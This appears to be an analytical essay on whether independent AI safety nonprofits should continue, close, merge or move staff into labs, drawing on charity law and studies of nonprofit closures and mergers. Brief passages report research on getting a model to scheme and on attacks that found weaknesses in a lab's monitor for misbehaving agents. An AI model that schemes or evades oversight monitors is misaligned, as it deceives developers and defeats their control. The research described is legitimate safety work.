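# When independent AI safety research organizations should close, merge or move staff into labs

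## The organizations, their options and how to compare them

Independent AI safety organizations, most of them small nonprofits, study or test advanced AI without belonging to the companies that build it. They focus on the risk that AI systems will cause serious harm, above all by pursuing goals nobody intended, and on what developers could do about it. The most important developers are the labs, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not they have been released).

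Labs also hire safety researchers, from the same small pool as independent organizations. The staff, directors and funders of an independent organization therefore keep having to ask whether its people and money would do more good elsewhere. The organization can carry on as it is, close, merge with another independent group, or let its staff move into a lab.

### What the organizations do and who pays for them

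Some of the work is theoretical. Resolution, a new nonprofit that brings together researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, looks for principled reasons to believe that a model that behaves well in tests will keep behaving well in situations its developers cannot control. Among other things, it hopes to prove an asymptotic guarantee, which would show that the chance of unsafe behaviour under some training method shrinks to a tolerable level as training time and data grow. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the kind of system behind today's frontier models. Resolution therefore plans to prove results under assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

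Empirical research means running experiments on models. In one project at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, a researcher tried to get Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus to scheme without building the scheming in by hand. A model schemes when it behaves well in training or testing to protect aims its developers do not share. Researchers run such experiments to get an example of the problem they can study before it appears unexpectedly in an important setting.

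METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) evaluates what AI agents can do on a computer, from suggesting small code edits to carrying out AI research unaided. More recently it has studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. METR acts as an outside evaluator when it tests a lab's models or reviews the lab's safety claims. Evaluation and experiment overlap. In October 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood employee published the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's internal system for catching misbehaving agents. They found several new weaknesses.

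Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its backers include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and the AI Security Institute. In August 2026 METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Resolution wants $100–150 million to start with. Smaller groups do not get an equal share of this money, and Resolution acknowledges that large organizations have an advantage with funders.

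Even a strict funding policy leaves some dependence on labs. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but the companies provide it with large amounts of free model usage.

### The options

An organization that continues keeps its present mission and legal form and replaces staff as they leave. Nobody has to argue for this option, which is a reason to examine it as closely as the alternatives. An organization that closes finishes its work or hands it over, pays its debts and passes on any remaining assets. In a merger, two or more independent organizations become one and stay outside the labs.

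Moving into a lab is a form of absorption, the transfer of staff, work or assets into a larger body. A lab can hire researchers one at a time, without the organization ever making a decision. It can also hire a whole team together, perhaps with an understanding that the team will continue its line of work. Or it can buy assets such as code, data or equipment, with or without hiring the people who made them. When a lab absorbs a safety group, it usually wants the people most, since it can already read the group's papers and run any code the group has published.

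Employee-like access is a middle option in which outside researchers use a lab's internal tools and information while someone else employs them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

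The idea is older than that announcement. The Redwood researcher behind the scheming experiment did most of the work at Redwood, then became a contractor at Anthropic to get fuller access to its models. The researcher asked for as little pay as possible, received no equity and accepted a duty of confidentiality. Even so, anyone who hopes to have such access renewed has a reason to go easy on the company that grants it.

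### Independence, access and influence

People discussing these options often fail to distinguish independence, access and influence. Independence depends on who employs the researchers, who pays them and who can stop them publishing. Access is what they can see and use, such as unreleased models and internal documents. Influence is whether a lab acts differently because of the researchers.

Two pieces of METR's work on Anthropic, published about two weeks apart, show that an evaluator can have more access but less independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in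 October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had taken place. Outside readers could therefore check less of the evidence behind the conclusions, even though the evaluators had seen more. Two cases from one evaluator and one lab do not establish a general rule, but they do show that access should not be treated as a proxy for independence.

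Anthropic says that evaluators need independence, among other things, and should hold no equity in the company they assess. But they may still receive fees from that company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators inside the company, though Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better.

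SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that under the standards that bind accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself. Gyges also objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR could partly address the first objection by moving offices and having fewer social ties to lab staff. Greater independence would not address the second, because even an evaluator with no ties to the lab would lack the power to compel it to do anything. Moving staff into a lab gives up independence for access, usually in the hope of influence, so the case for moving them needs evidence that they would gain that influence.

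### What the law allows

Many American nonprofits are 501(c)(3) charities, named after the section of the tax code that exempts them from income tax. To qualify, a charity must permanently dedicate its assets to an exempt purpose, according to the IRS's guidance *Organizational test*. If it dissolves, its assets must go to an exempt purpose, or to federal, state or local government for a public purpose. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) denies exempt status to an organization whose articles would give its assets to its members or shareholders instead.

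The IRS enforces this. Its *Determination Letter 201451034* (2014) concerns a charity that ran bingo games for senior citizens. When the charity dissolved, it gave 72% of its remaining assets to recipients that were not exempt charities, which its own governing documents prohibited, and the IRS revoked its tax-exempt status.

A charity that closes cannot give its money, equipment or intellectual property to a lab. The lab can buy assets, but it must pay fair value, because a lower price would transfer charitable property to private owners. The proceeds must stay in charitable use. Directors who expect jobs or shares from the buyer have a conflict of interest and should leave the decision to others.

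Charity law protects a charity's money but doesn't stop its staff from leaving. A researcher may resign and join a lab, and California, where several of these groups work, voids most contract terms that would prevent it. A lab wants the team, and it could hire every researcher a charity has without owing the charity anything. The board would then have grants but nobody to carry out the work, and would have to recruit new researchers or close the charity.

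The rules in England and Wales are much the same. The Charity Commission's *How to close a charity* directs trustees to the dissolution clause in their governing document, and the law firm Willans adds that surplus funds cannot go to trustees, members or staff.

Some groups are not charities themselves and operate through fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives tax-deductible donations on a project's behalf. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes the two common forms. Under Model A, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor. The sponsor employs the staff, owns the assets and has the final say over what the project does, generally for a fee of 10–15% of donations. Under Model C, the project remains a separate body that runs its own affairs. The sponsor receives donations and passes them on as grants, typically for a fee of 4–9%.

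The leaders of a Model A project cannot merge it or sell its assets on their own authority, and the project may lose money if its sponsor gets into financial trouble. The leaders mostly control only whether they themselves stay. Northeastern University School of Law advises projects to write exit terms into the contract at the start, including how assets will transfer. A project can become independent of its host. METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a standalone nonprofit in December 2023.

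### A rough way to compare the options

The comparison below is the author's own simplification and comes from no published model. It is useful mainly for showing what someone who favours a move has to believe. Count the organization's present research as 1. Moving its staff into a lab is better when

k × s × (1 − r) + f > 1 + w

Here k is the productivity gain from lab access, so k = 2 means the same people get twice as much done. The term s is the share of the original work that continues after the move, so s = 0.5 if the researchers end up spending half their time on the lab's more pressing problems. The term r is the share of the value that the lab would have got from another hire anyway. On the same side, f is the value of the grant money released once the lab pays the salaries. On the other side, w is the public value of an outside voice, which the move gives up.

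With the invented values k = 2, r = 0.3, f = 0.3 and w = 0.2, staying is worth 1.2. If half the original work survives, moving is worth 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, so the staff should stay. If 80% survives, moving is worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.42, so they should go. Moving is better when s, the share of the work that survives, is above about 0.64.

Even on the generous assumption that moving doubles everyone's productivity, it does not come out ahead when half the work is lost. The two options only tie, at 1.0 each, even if the outside voice is given no value. The result is nearly as sensitive to r. If s stays at 0.8 but the lab could have got 60% of the value from somebody else, the value of moving drops to 0.94.

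Resolution's founders have explained their choice not to join a lab in terms that fit this scheme quite well. They grant that joining one would have removed difficulties with model access, security and seeing how training is going, which is an argument about k. But they also cite the pull of urgent near-term work inside labs, which lowers s. And they think they may find only obstacles to alignment (getting an AI system to have the aims its developers intend), in which case "it is easier to be loud from the outside", which is an argument about w. The founders gave these reasons after they had decided, and they didn't estimate how large any of the effects would be.

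The formula assumes that the whole organization moves at once. When a lab hires just one person, the organization usually keeps the grant and refills the post, so f is close to zero and the loss is only the difference between the person who left and the replacement.

Employee-like access should be compared as a separate option. The staff keep their agenda, so s stays near 1. The lab fills no post, so r drops out, and no grant money is freed. If, again using made-up figures, this access raises productivity to 1.5 and caution about losing it cuts the outside voice from 0.2 to 0.1, the total is 1.6, which is higher than for staying put or for the better of the two moves. Where a lab offers such access, joining the lab therefore has to be better than that option, not just better than the status quo. The option's weakness is that the lab decides whether to offer access and for how long.

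To decide whether to close, an organization can replace everything on the left except f with the value of what its staff would do next. It should close when that value and the released money together exceed 1 + w. The formula is biased, however, because it discounts work inside the lab for what another hire would have done but counts the organization's present research at full value, even if another group would have produced much of it anyway. An organization that now has many competitors in its field should therefore use a number below 1 for its present research.

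For a merger, the research of both groups together counts as 1, r and f drop out, and k stands for the gain from pooling. Resolution expects gains from spreading the cost of security over more research and from closer contact. It argues that groups which share ideas every six months will get very few cycles if superintelligence is a few years off. The share s still applies, because reorganization also ends projects. Charity law in England and Wales raises s slightly, because when the receiving charity has wider purposes, the Charity Commission normally requires it to keep using the old charity's funds for the old purposes. The voice term also needs care, since one larger organization may be heard more widely than two small ones but can take only one public position at a time.

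None of the terms is easy to measure, and some are nearly impossible to measure. Accounts show how much grant money a move would release, but f depends on the next best use of that money. The terms of a grant may also limit what the organization can do with the unspent part. Resolution reports that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks in spending the money already on offer, which suggests that released funds can be worth much less than their face value. After a move, outsiders can estimate s from what the researchers publish, but the estimate may miss a lot because labs do not publish everything. Before the move, they can only go by what has been promised. To measure k properly, someone would have to run the same team inside and outside a lab at once. Nobody can observe r, because the other hire never happened. The term w has no natural unit,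 and most of it may come from a single warning that an organization might never need to give.

Two other effects have no term of their own. Staff inside a lab may influence its decisions, and anyone who expects that influence to be large can subtract it from w. Their work may also help the lab build more powerful models sooner. That harm counts against k and, on a pessimistic enough view, could cancel the entire gain from access.

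## Studies of why nonprofits close and how their mergers turn out

AI safety groups are too few, and most are too young, to provide useful statistics on how they end. Scholars have studied the closure of ordinary charities since at least the 1980s. Most of this work is American and concerns organizations that run things like clinics, classes, youth programmes and dance companies. The research on closure is decent, though its lessons apply less well to AI safety groups than one might hope. The research on mergers is considerably weaker, but its findings are more positive.

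### How anyone knows that a charity has closed

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of charities in Minneapolis–St. Paul. Researchers drew a 20% random sample, stratified by field, from the IRS's list of charities in the metropolitan area, leaving out foundations and churches. They interviewed 229 charities in 1980 and 1981 and returned to them three times by 1994. By then 74 had left the study, but only 39 of those had closed, meaning that the community could no longer use their services. The rest had merged, moved, changed legal form or stopped taking part.

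*Tales from the Grave* (Hager, Galaskiewicz, Bielefeld and Pins, 1996) used this panel to report former managers' explanations of why their organizations had died. *How Nonprofits Close* (Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz, 2005) studied the closures more systematically, using interviews about 31 of the closed organizations. Ten of these had at least two witnesses, who did not always agree. The researchers diagrammed which events had caused which in each account, sorted hundreds of events into 31 categories, and checked how often the same causal sequences recurred. Most of the organizations had been very small, with little or no paid staff, and their average age at closure was 13.4 years.

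Lu, Shon and Zhang followed 272,729 American charities through their tax returns from 2005 to 2015 in *How Do Nonprofits Fail?* (2019), which a journal published as *Understanding the Dissolution of Nonprofit Organizations* (2020). A charity that files no return for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption, and the researchers counted it as dissolved if it never got the exemption back. By that test, 9,663 charities (3.5%) dissolved. The paper uses a Cox model, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the chance that a charity dissolves in a given year, if it has survived until then.

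The 3.5% is probably too low. Cleaning the data removed more than half of the charities, mostly because their records had missing or impossible values, and charities close to dissolving seem more likely than most to file such records. About 0.7% of charities in the cleaned sample dissolved each year, while an earlier estimate that Lu and colleagues cite put the annual exit rate for 1989–2000 at 2.14%.

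Filing records are also wrong about some individual organizations. For *Life, Death, and Zombies*, Searing (2020) used official files to select small, young mental health nonprofits in Albany, Buffalo and Syracuse, so that she could compare living and dead ones. She contacted 20, and eight took part. Four of the eight appeared dead in the files, but when she interviewed the people who had run them, she found that only one was clearly dead. Another was operating normally, and a third was what Searing calls a zombie, which had never formally disbanded but no longer pursued its mission. The fourth had "reincarnated", meaning that most of its people had disbanded it and started another organization with a similar purpose. Of the four that appeared alive, one had lost its tax exemption and regained it.

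Eight organizations are too few to estimate an error rate. But the kinds of mistake matter when considering small research groups, where the same few people can easily close one organization and start another. Records would then show one closure and one new organization, although the work may hardly have paused.

### What closes them

Former insiders rarely gave Duckles and colleagues a single cause. The counts below therefore overlap.

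| What happened before the closure | Organizations, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Insiders left, lost commitment or fought | 24 |
| Funding fell, clients left or the public lost interest | 21 |
| The organization expanded or cut back | 18 |
| It had a financial crisis | 15 |
| A programme failed | 11 |
| It completed its mission | 6 |

Money trouble is common in these cases but is seldom the only problem. One arts organization raised money with a performance by a big name, tried the same thing again, didn't get the revenue it expected, laid off staff and moved to close. That could be called a financial failure or a programme failure. Duckles and colleagues suspect that finance matters less than people assume. The ten organizations that fitted their fullest model of decline still fitted after they removed financial crisis from it. The test is weaker than it sounds, though, because "decreased funding"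 stayed in the model under another heading.

Finances play a bigger role in the studies that use large datasets. Park, Shon and Lu found in *Predicting Organizational Mortality* that nonprofits with better solvency, profitability and margins were less likely to dissolve, but they found no such link for liquidity. Lu and colleagues found that a charity with its income spread evenly over four types of revenue had about a 40% lower risk of dissolving than a similar charity with only one type. Charities that earned most of their income from fees had a risk about 6% lower than the others. They call these results correlations. A charity may both attract varied income and survive because it is well run.

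The studies also disagree on which income is safest. In *Structural embeddedness and the liability of newness among nonprofit organizations*, Hager, Galaskiewicz and Larson (2004) found that charities in the Minneapolis–St. Paul panel were less likely to close if they depended more on private donations. Chambré and Fatt (2002) concluded that the survival of start-ups depends heavily on finding stable funding, particularly from public sources, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Growing Pains*. A donor-funded research group probably shouldn't rely heavily on either result.

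The loss of a leader can close a small organization even when nothing else is wrong. In one of the cases that Duckles and colleagues collected, an accident left the director unable to work, and the organization closed because nobody could replace the director. Another organization, which ran marriage workshops for Jewish couples, closed after losing the rabbinical couple who taught them. An arts group closed after its two directors divorced and one left the area, leaving too few staff to continue. Each of these organizations depended on one or two people. Insiders left, lost heart or quarrelled in 24 of 31 closures, so a board should know who could take over each important job, even when the organization's finances are healthy.

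Conflict appeared in only seven of the 31 stories. Searing found severe internal conflict only in organizations that were dead or nearly so, while all the clearly living ones had some conflict with outsiders, which may have held them together. This distinction looks plausible but rests on very few cases. Almost half of the organizations she studied decided everything by consensus and expected dissenters to stay away from meetings, which let disagreements grow.

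Young and small organizations close more often. The Minneapolis–St. Paul closures, the national tax data and most earlier research fit this pattern. Sociologists call the effect of youth the "liability of newness", a phrase that goes back to Arthur Stinchcombe's work in 1965. According to Searing, Stinchcombe's explanation was that new organizations must bring in skills from outside, find their routines by trial and error, and manage without established allies or clients. One of Searing's interviewees said that funders want credibility, but "credibility goes to those who have grown".

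However, the closure rate can fall with age even if no individual charity becomes safer. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all new charities are fragile, with a fixed 20% chance of closing each year, and half are sturdy, with a fixed 2% chance. In the first year 11% close. Ten years later most of the fragile ones have gone, and the closure rate among those left is about 4%. So a young research group cannot assume that its risk will fall just because it survives a few more years. It needs to know whether it is acquiring the routines and allies that Stinchcombe had in mind.

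Outside allies seem to matter a lot to young nonprofits' survival. *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness* (Singh, Tucker and House, 1986) found evidence that young social service organizations die more because outsiders do not yet accept them than because their internal workings are poorly coordinated. Hager and colleagues found that government funding reduced the effect of age on closure, perhaps because a government grant gives the recipient credibility as well as money. Governments may also choose to fund young organizations that would have survived anyway.

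Lee and Sullivan, in *Exploring the Dynamics of Human Service Nonprofit Dissolution*, found that American human service nonprofits dissolved more often between 2007 and 2018 where such organizations were densely packed. Organizational ecologists, who study organizations roughly as biologists study populations, expect closures to follow a U-shape as a field grows. Many organizations fail at first, when there are few of them and donors don't yet take them seriously. Failures become rarer as the field gains standing, then more common again when there are too many groups for the money available.

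Finally, some organizations close because they have achieved their goal. Six of the 31 in Minneapolis–St. Paul gave this reason, among them a grassroots campaign that won a change in local government and then stopped meeting. In the standard story, a charity finds a new cause instead, as the March of Dimes did when the Salk vaccine was about to eliminate polio in the 1950s. Duckles and colleagues cite their six cases as a reason to doubt that charities always do this. Searing found that organizations aimed at one particular law or regulation were prone to close when it passed, failed or changed, though some then re-formed around a related target.

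### What a death rate leaves out

A board cannot tell from any of this whether to close. It needs to know whether its people and money would do more good elsewhere, and a death rate measures only how often organizations close. Suppose 20 of 100 charities would serve their cause better by closing, and ten of the 100 close. The death rate is 10% whether all ten were among those 20 or none were.

The one organization in Searing's small sample that had closed completely also had the most satisfied clients and the largest paid staff. One case proves little, but it is a reason not to treat survival as a mark of quality. Lu and colleagues similarly note that a dissolved charity in their data may have failed, finished its mission, merged or become a for-profit company.

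The interviews with closed organizations have a further gap, because nobody asked the survivors the same questions. Twenty-one of the 31 closed organizations lost outside support. If only a tenth of surviving charities also lost it, the loss is a strong warning sign of closure. If two thirds of them did, it is common across the sector and does little to predict closure. Duckles and colleagues recognize this problem. Their method works best when it can compare cases with an outcome to cases without it, but every organization they had interviewed about had closed. They could therefore show how closures unfold, but not which troubled organizations will close, much less which ones should.

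Organizations can also survive despite performing badly. The best-known account of this is Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker's *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), which argues that it happens because different people care about performance and survival. Owners and funders mostly want results, but employees, clients, suppliers and local politicians may depend on the organization's survival whether or not it performs well. If this second group has enough power to keep the organization open but not to improve it, it can go on failing for decades.

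Charities seem especially prone to this. A company's owners lose money when it does badly and can sell it or shut it down. A charity has no owners, its directors cannot keep the money saved by closing it, and its results are often too hard to measure for anyone to prove that it is failing. Duckles and colleagues, who cite Meyer and Zucker for this reason, found that only 39 of the 229 charities they studied closed in about fourteen years. They suggest that nonprofits may be very robust or may outlive their usefulness.

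The same interviews contain some evidence against the gloomier explanation. The researchers expected fierce resistance to closure but did not find it. People told them that their organization had "died gracefully", or that everyone just stopped meeting. But most of those organizations had few salaries to pay and little money. The staff of a research nonprofit with twenty employees, a lease and two years of unspent grants have far more reason to keep it going, and nothing in the Minneapolis–St. Paul interviews suggests that it would close as easily. If Meyer and Zucker are right, closing too soon is a smaller danger for a well-funded group than never having anyone inside it with a strong reason to ask whether it should close.

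### Mergers in Chicago and Minnesota

*Mergers as a Strategy for Success* (Haider, Cooper and Maktoufi, 2016), from the Metropolitan Chicago Nonprofit Merger Research Project, examines 25 mergers completed in the Chicago area between 2004 and 2014. In 22 of them (88%), interviewees from both the acquiring and the acquired organizations felt that the organization was better off afterwards. Supporters of mergers quote this figure more than any other. The study drew on interviews with more than 100 people and describes five of the mergers in depth. It also covers four cases in which no lasting merger resulted.

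In 20 of the 25 mergers, the partners had a prior relationship or had worked together. The acquiring organization had been through a merger before in 15 cases. The acquired organization made the first approach in 15 cases, which suggests that it was often a willing partner. Almost all the organizations, including those in financial trouble, gave growth as their main aim.

The Minnesota study, *Success Factors in Nonprofit Mergers* (MAP for Nonprofits and Wilder Research, 2012), covered 41 mergers of organizations that serve the public directly. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Merger Secrets to Success*, the mergers took place between January 1999 and June 2010, and the researchers interviewed 201 people, three to eight per merger. The interviewees for each merger included at least one executive director, one board member and one representative of the organization that had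 dissolved. The researchers also examined public tax returns, so the study does not rely only on participants' opinions.

Nonprofit Quarterly's *Creating Fertile Soil for the Merger Option* explains that, to qualify for the study, two or more organizations had to become one legal entity and transfer programmes or services as well as assets or staff. The researchers started from thirty factors that people in the field already believed to affect success, collected through focus groups and interviews with directors, funders and others. This approach is sensible, but it makes the study better suited to assessing existing beliefs than to finding new factors.

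The departure of a chief executive often triggers a merger. Wilder Research's *What do we know about nonprofit mergers?* (2011), a literature review done in preparation for the Minnesota study, lists the loss of an executive, especially a long-serving one, among the most frequent triggers. If both organizations have a director, one of the two usually has to give up the top job. A vacancy removes that problem before negotiations begin, and the organization without a director gets a new one without running a search. Haider and colleagues likewise found that chief executives often start merger talks, especially when the post is changing hands, and that succession can become one of the most contentious issues between the parties.

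A vacancy for director makes a merger easier, but isn't in itself a good reason to merge. Bridgespan Group (2014), a nonprofit consultancy, criticizes leaders because they tend to turn to mergers reactively, to escape money trouble or a leadership gap. A board that has just lost its director is badly placed to judge a partner, because the person who knew the organization best has gone and the alternative to merging is a tiresome search for a replacement. The board should at least find out who it could hire before deciding that it has to merge.

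*Nonprofits missing the boat by not merging* (Bertagnoli, 2016), a Crain's article on the Chicago research, describes obstacles to merging, including the time and money required, the search for a suitable partner, and the slow process of forming a common culture after the merger. In 20 of the 25 Chicago cases the parties brought in an outside consultant or facilitator, and in 11 of them donors paid part or most of the costs.

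A merger probably costs a research group more in working time than in money. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that two groups lose a fifth of one year's combined output to negotiations, new systems and settling who reports to whom, and that the merged group then gets 5% more done each year. It would take four years to make up the lost output, or one year if the gain were 20%. Anyone who expects the next two or three years to be decisive for AI would therefore need to expect a large, quick gain to justify a merger, and has reason to be suspicious of one whose main attraction is cheaper administration.

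### How much to believe the 88%

The 88% success rate covers only completed mergers. Talks that collapse after six months still use up directors' and lawyers' time, but the figure excludes them. Haider and colleagues also examined four other cases, which include mergers that never happened and "divorces", in which merged organizations separated again. Counting all four as failures would lower the success rate from 22 out of 25 to 22 out of 29, or 76%. That figure is still not very informative, because nobody knows how many attempts fail for each one that succeeds, and walking away from a bad merger is arguably a success.

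Studies of mergers also have survivor bias, because researchers can most easily interview people about a merger when the merged organization still exists and someone there is willing to talk. Studies of closures give some idea of how often researchers fail to get an interview. In Minneapolis–St. Paul, the interviewer could not find or persuade anyone from six of 37 closed organizations, and Searing got no interview from 12 of the 20 she approached. People whose merger ended badly are presumably no more willing to talk.

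Another limitation is that board members and executives supplied many of the answers, and in 85% of the Chicago cases a board chair or board member had been the merger's chief advocate. Someone who has spent a year persuading colleagues to merge is unlikely to tell an interviewer that it was a mistake. Staff who lost their jobs, or clients whose programme ended, might well rate the outcome differently. Interviewing both sides helps because it includes people from the organization that gave up its independence, but leaders on both sides agreed to the merger and may be inclined to defend it.

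The people behind the Chicago study also had a stake in its findings. Mission Plus Strategy Consulting, a nonprofit restructuring firm, commissioned it, and the firm's president was one of three co-chairs of the research advisory committee. Another co-chair ran the Chicago Foundation for Women, which was a partner in the project, helped fund it, and appears in the report as one of five successful mergers. The introduction describes the report's main thrust as showing that mergers can be effective. The report discloses all of this, and none of it makes the interviews false, but the study looks roughly as one would expect if its backers already liked mergers.

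The biggest weakness is that Haider and colleagues' main result compares an organization after its merger with the organizations before it, rather than with what would have happened without the merger. Even perfectly candid witnesses and disinterested sponsors would not fix this. Charities often merge at a low point, after losing a director or a large grant, and some would have recovered anyway. If a charity's income varies between $400,000 and $600,000 and it merges after a $400,000 year, the next year will probably be better whatever effect the merger had.

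A better test would compare organizations that merged with organizations whose serious merger negotiations fell through for an accidental reason, such as an unexpected liability in a lease. Both groups would have wanted to merge and found a willing partner, so later differences between them would be better evidence of the effects of merging. Four uncompleted cases are too few for this comparison.

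For the same reason, the figure of 80% for prior relationships does not show that knowing your partner makes a merger work. Three of the 25 mergers fell short of the "better off" standard, and five took place between organizations without prior ties. If all three disappointing mergers were among those five, the success rate was 100% with prior ties and 40% without. If all three were among the 20 with prior ties, the rates were 85% with them and 100% without. Both cases fit the two headline percentages. Prior collaboration is still a good idea, because a joint project lets two groups discover that they can't get along while it is still easy to part ways, but this argument rests on common sense and gets little support from the Chicago percentages.

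The unflattering findings deserve more trust than the flattering one because interviewees had no motive to invent them. Haider and colleagues report that almost all of the merging organizations had trouble keeping staff. Haider's co-authors, Cooper and Maktoufi, examined retention again in *Identity and integration*, a study of 13 merger cases, as one influence on a merged organization's identity. A research group that loses a quarter of its staff in a merger may lose the only people who understood half of its projects, whereas a food bank with the same losses would still have its warehouse, vans and contracts.

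*Nonprofit Mergers That Work*, an article by the study's team in Stanford Social Innovation Review, admits that the sector still doesn't know much about nonprofit mergers, then recommends them. It is fair to conclude that many leaders who complete a merger don't regret it, but it is still unclear how often merging is better than staying separate.

### When funding falls across the board

The 2008 recession put strong pressure on charities to merge, but Bridgespan Group counted registered mergers in four states and found the overall rate largely unchanged from 2007 to 2012, despite cuts in government funding and private donations. Child and family services were an exception in the two states where Bridgespan could look at separate fields, and in Massachusetts the typical merger had become a large nonprofit absorbing smaller ones. Many people had predicted more mergers. Haider and colleagues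 recall one expert's suggestion that as many as 100,000 organizations might not survive, and a report that a fifth of nonprofit leaders expected mergers to play a big part in their response.

Struggling charities have trouble merging because a merger takes money and attention they can't spare, and a healthy partner may not want their debts. Some organizations closed, including Chicago's Hull House, one of the most famous social service institutions in the country. Haider and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether a merger would have saved it. A research group that might ever want to merge should therefore discuss it with potential partners while it still has a year or more of funding, because by the time it needs a partner it will be a much less attractive one.

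The US funding cuts of 2025 and 2026 should eventually provide another test of why nonprofits close. They are a good test in one respect, because government cuts hit strong and weak charities alike. But a charity that stopped operating in 2025 and filed nothing afterwards would automatically lose its exemption only after missing the returns due in 2026, 2027 and 2028, so the method that Lu and colleagues used cannot yet count it. Even newer research relies on data from before the cuts. *Economic Embeddedness and Organizational Survival of U.S. Environmental Nonprofits*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses tax filings from 2016 to 2023 to map who gives grants to whom among environmental groups and examine how a group's place in that network affects its survival. The same question is worth studying in AI safety, where a few funders and regranting bodies connect most of the field.

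### Where the comparison with research groups breaks down

AI safety groups share some of the features that make small charities fragile. Many are young, they depend on a few key people, and their results are hard to measure. The findings about money apply poorly to these groups, but the evidence about departing leaders and fading commitment probably applies well, since it concerns how small teams stay together.

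Lu and colleagues found an apparent 40% reduction in risk from varied income, but they measured variety across contributions, fees, investments and other revenue, so all donations count as one type. A research group funded by ten independent foundations would score the same as one funded by a single billionaire, although the second is in more danger. METR, which has a spread of foundations and individual donors, would look almost completely undiversified. The result is therefore no evidence that a group should find more donors (which is a good idea for other reasons), let alone start charging labs for evaluations. Fee income would improve the group's score but make it somewhat less independent.

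Their findings on overhead need similar care. The risk of dissolution was lowest when pay and fundraising together made up 26.4% of expenses. But the pay figure, taken from a line on the tax return, covers only officers and key employees, and it averaged just 5.3% of spending. The 26.4% figure is therefore not a suitable target for a nonprofit whose main expense is researchers' salaries.

Research groups also differ from service charities in what they produce. Two literacy charities in neighbouring districts can teach twice as many children as one, but a second research group that proves the same theorem adds little beyond a check on the first proof, because anyone can use a published result. Overlap is therefore a stronger reason to close or merge in research than in social services, provided that the groups are doing the same work and not taking different approaches to one problem. The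 effects of closure differ as well. When a local charity closes, people nearby can be left without a service, whereas a research group's published work remains available but its unfinished projects and unwritten know-how may be lost.

Completed missions will be rarer among AI safety groups, because none will finish making AI safe in the way that a campaign wins a vote on local government. A narrower agenda can still run out, either because somebody solves the problem or because new models make the question irrelevant. The closest parallel is Searing's single-issue groups, which suggest that closing the organization and keeping the team together for a new purpose may be a respectable ending.

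Concentrated funding also gives funders more influence over whether groups close or merge. The typical service charity in these studies could lose a grant and look for another among many local sources. If two or three funders support most of a research field, a change of mind by one can threaten several groups at once, and those groups then compete for the same replacement money. A funder that supports two similar groups can also press them to merge. Participants in the Chicago mergers gave mixed reports of funders' involvement, even though they had other foundations to turn to.

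The largest difference between AI safety groups and the nonprofits in these studies is that labs can hire the safety groups' staff away. When the marriage workshops closed, no rich company was waiting to hire the teachers. A lab wants researchers most when their group has plenty of money, a good reputation and many allies, which are the same things that protect an ordinary charity. None of the financial warning signs would reveal this risk. A board would do better to ask its researchers, regularly and in private, whether they expect to be there next year.

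## AI safety organizations that closed, merged or lost staff to labs

The evidence from AI safety is a handful of cases rather than anything like the Minneapolis–St. Paul panel, and in most of them the main source is someone who ran the organization. The cases are still worth reading closely, partly because the reason given in an announcement often turns out to be incomplete.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

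The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005. It started with enough money for three years and lasted almost nineteen. FHI helped make AI safety a respectable academic subject, mainly through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and many people who now work on AI safety elsewhere spent time there.

Sandberg (2024), who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2006 until it closed, gives the fullest inside account of it in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant projects to cover costs. Up to 2016, the Oxford Martin School, a research school within the University of Oxford, supplied 60% of FHI's money, and the reinsurance company Amlin supplied another 20%. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now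 called Coefficient Giving, granted FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

FHI never spent a large part of the bigger grant. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had little capacity to process new appointments and froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, although it would have looked unusually secure from its grants alone.

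In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg recalls that it took 308 emails to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024) describes a COVID-19 forecasting project that was offered money but could not expand, partly because the university would have struggled to accept a grant for hiring outside software engineers.

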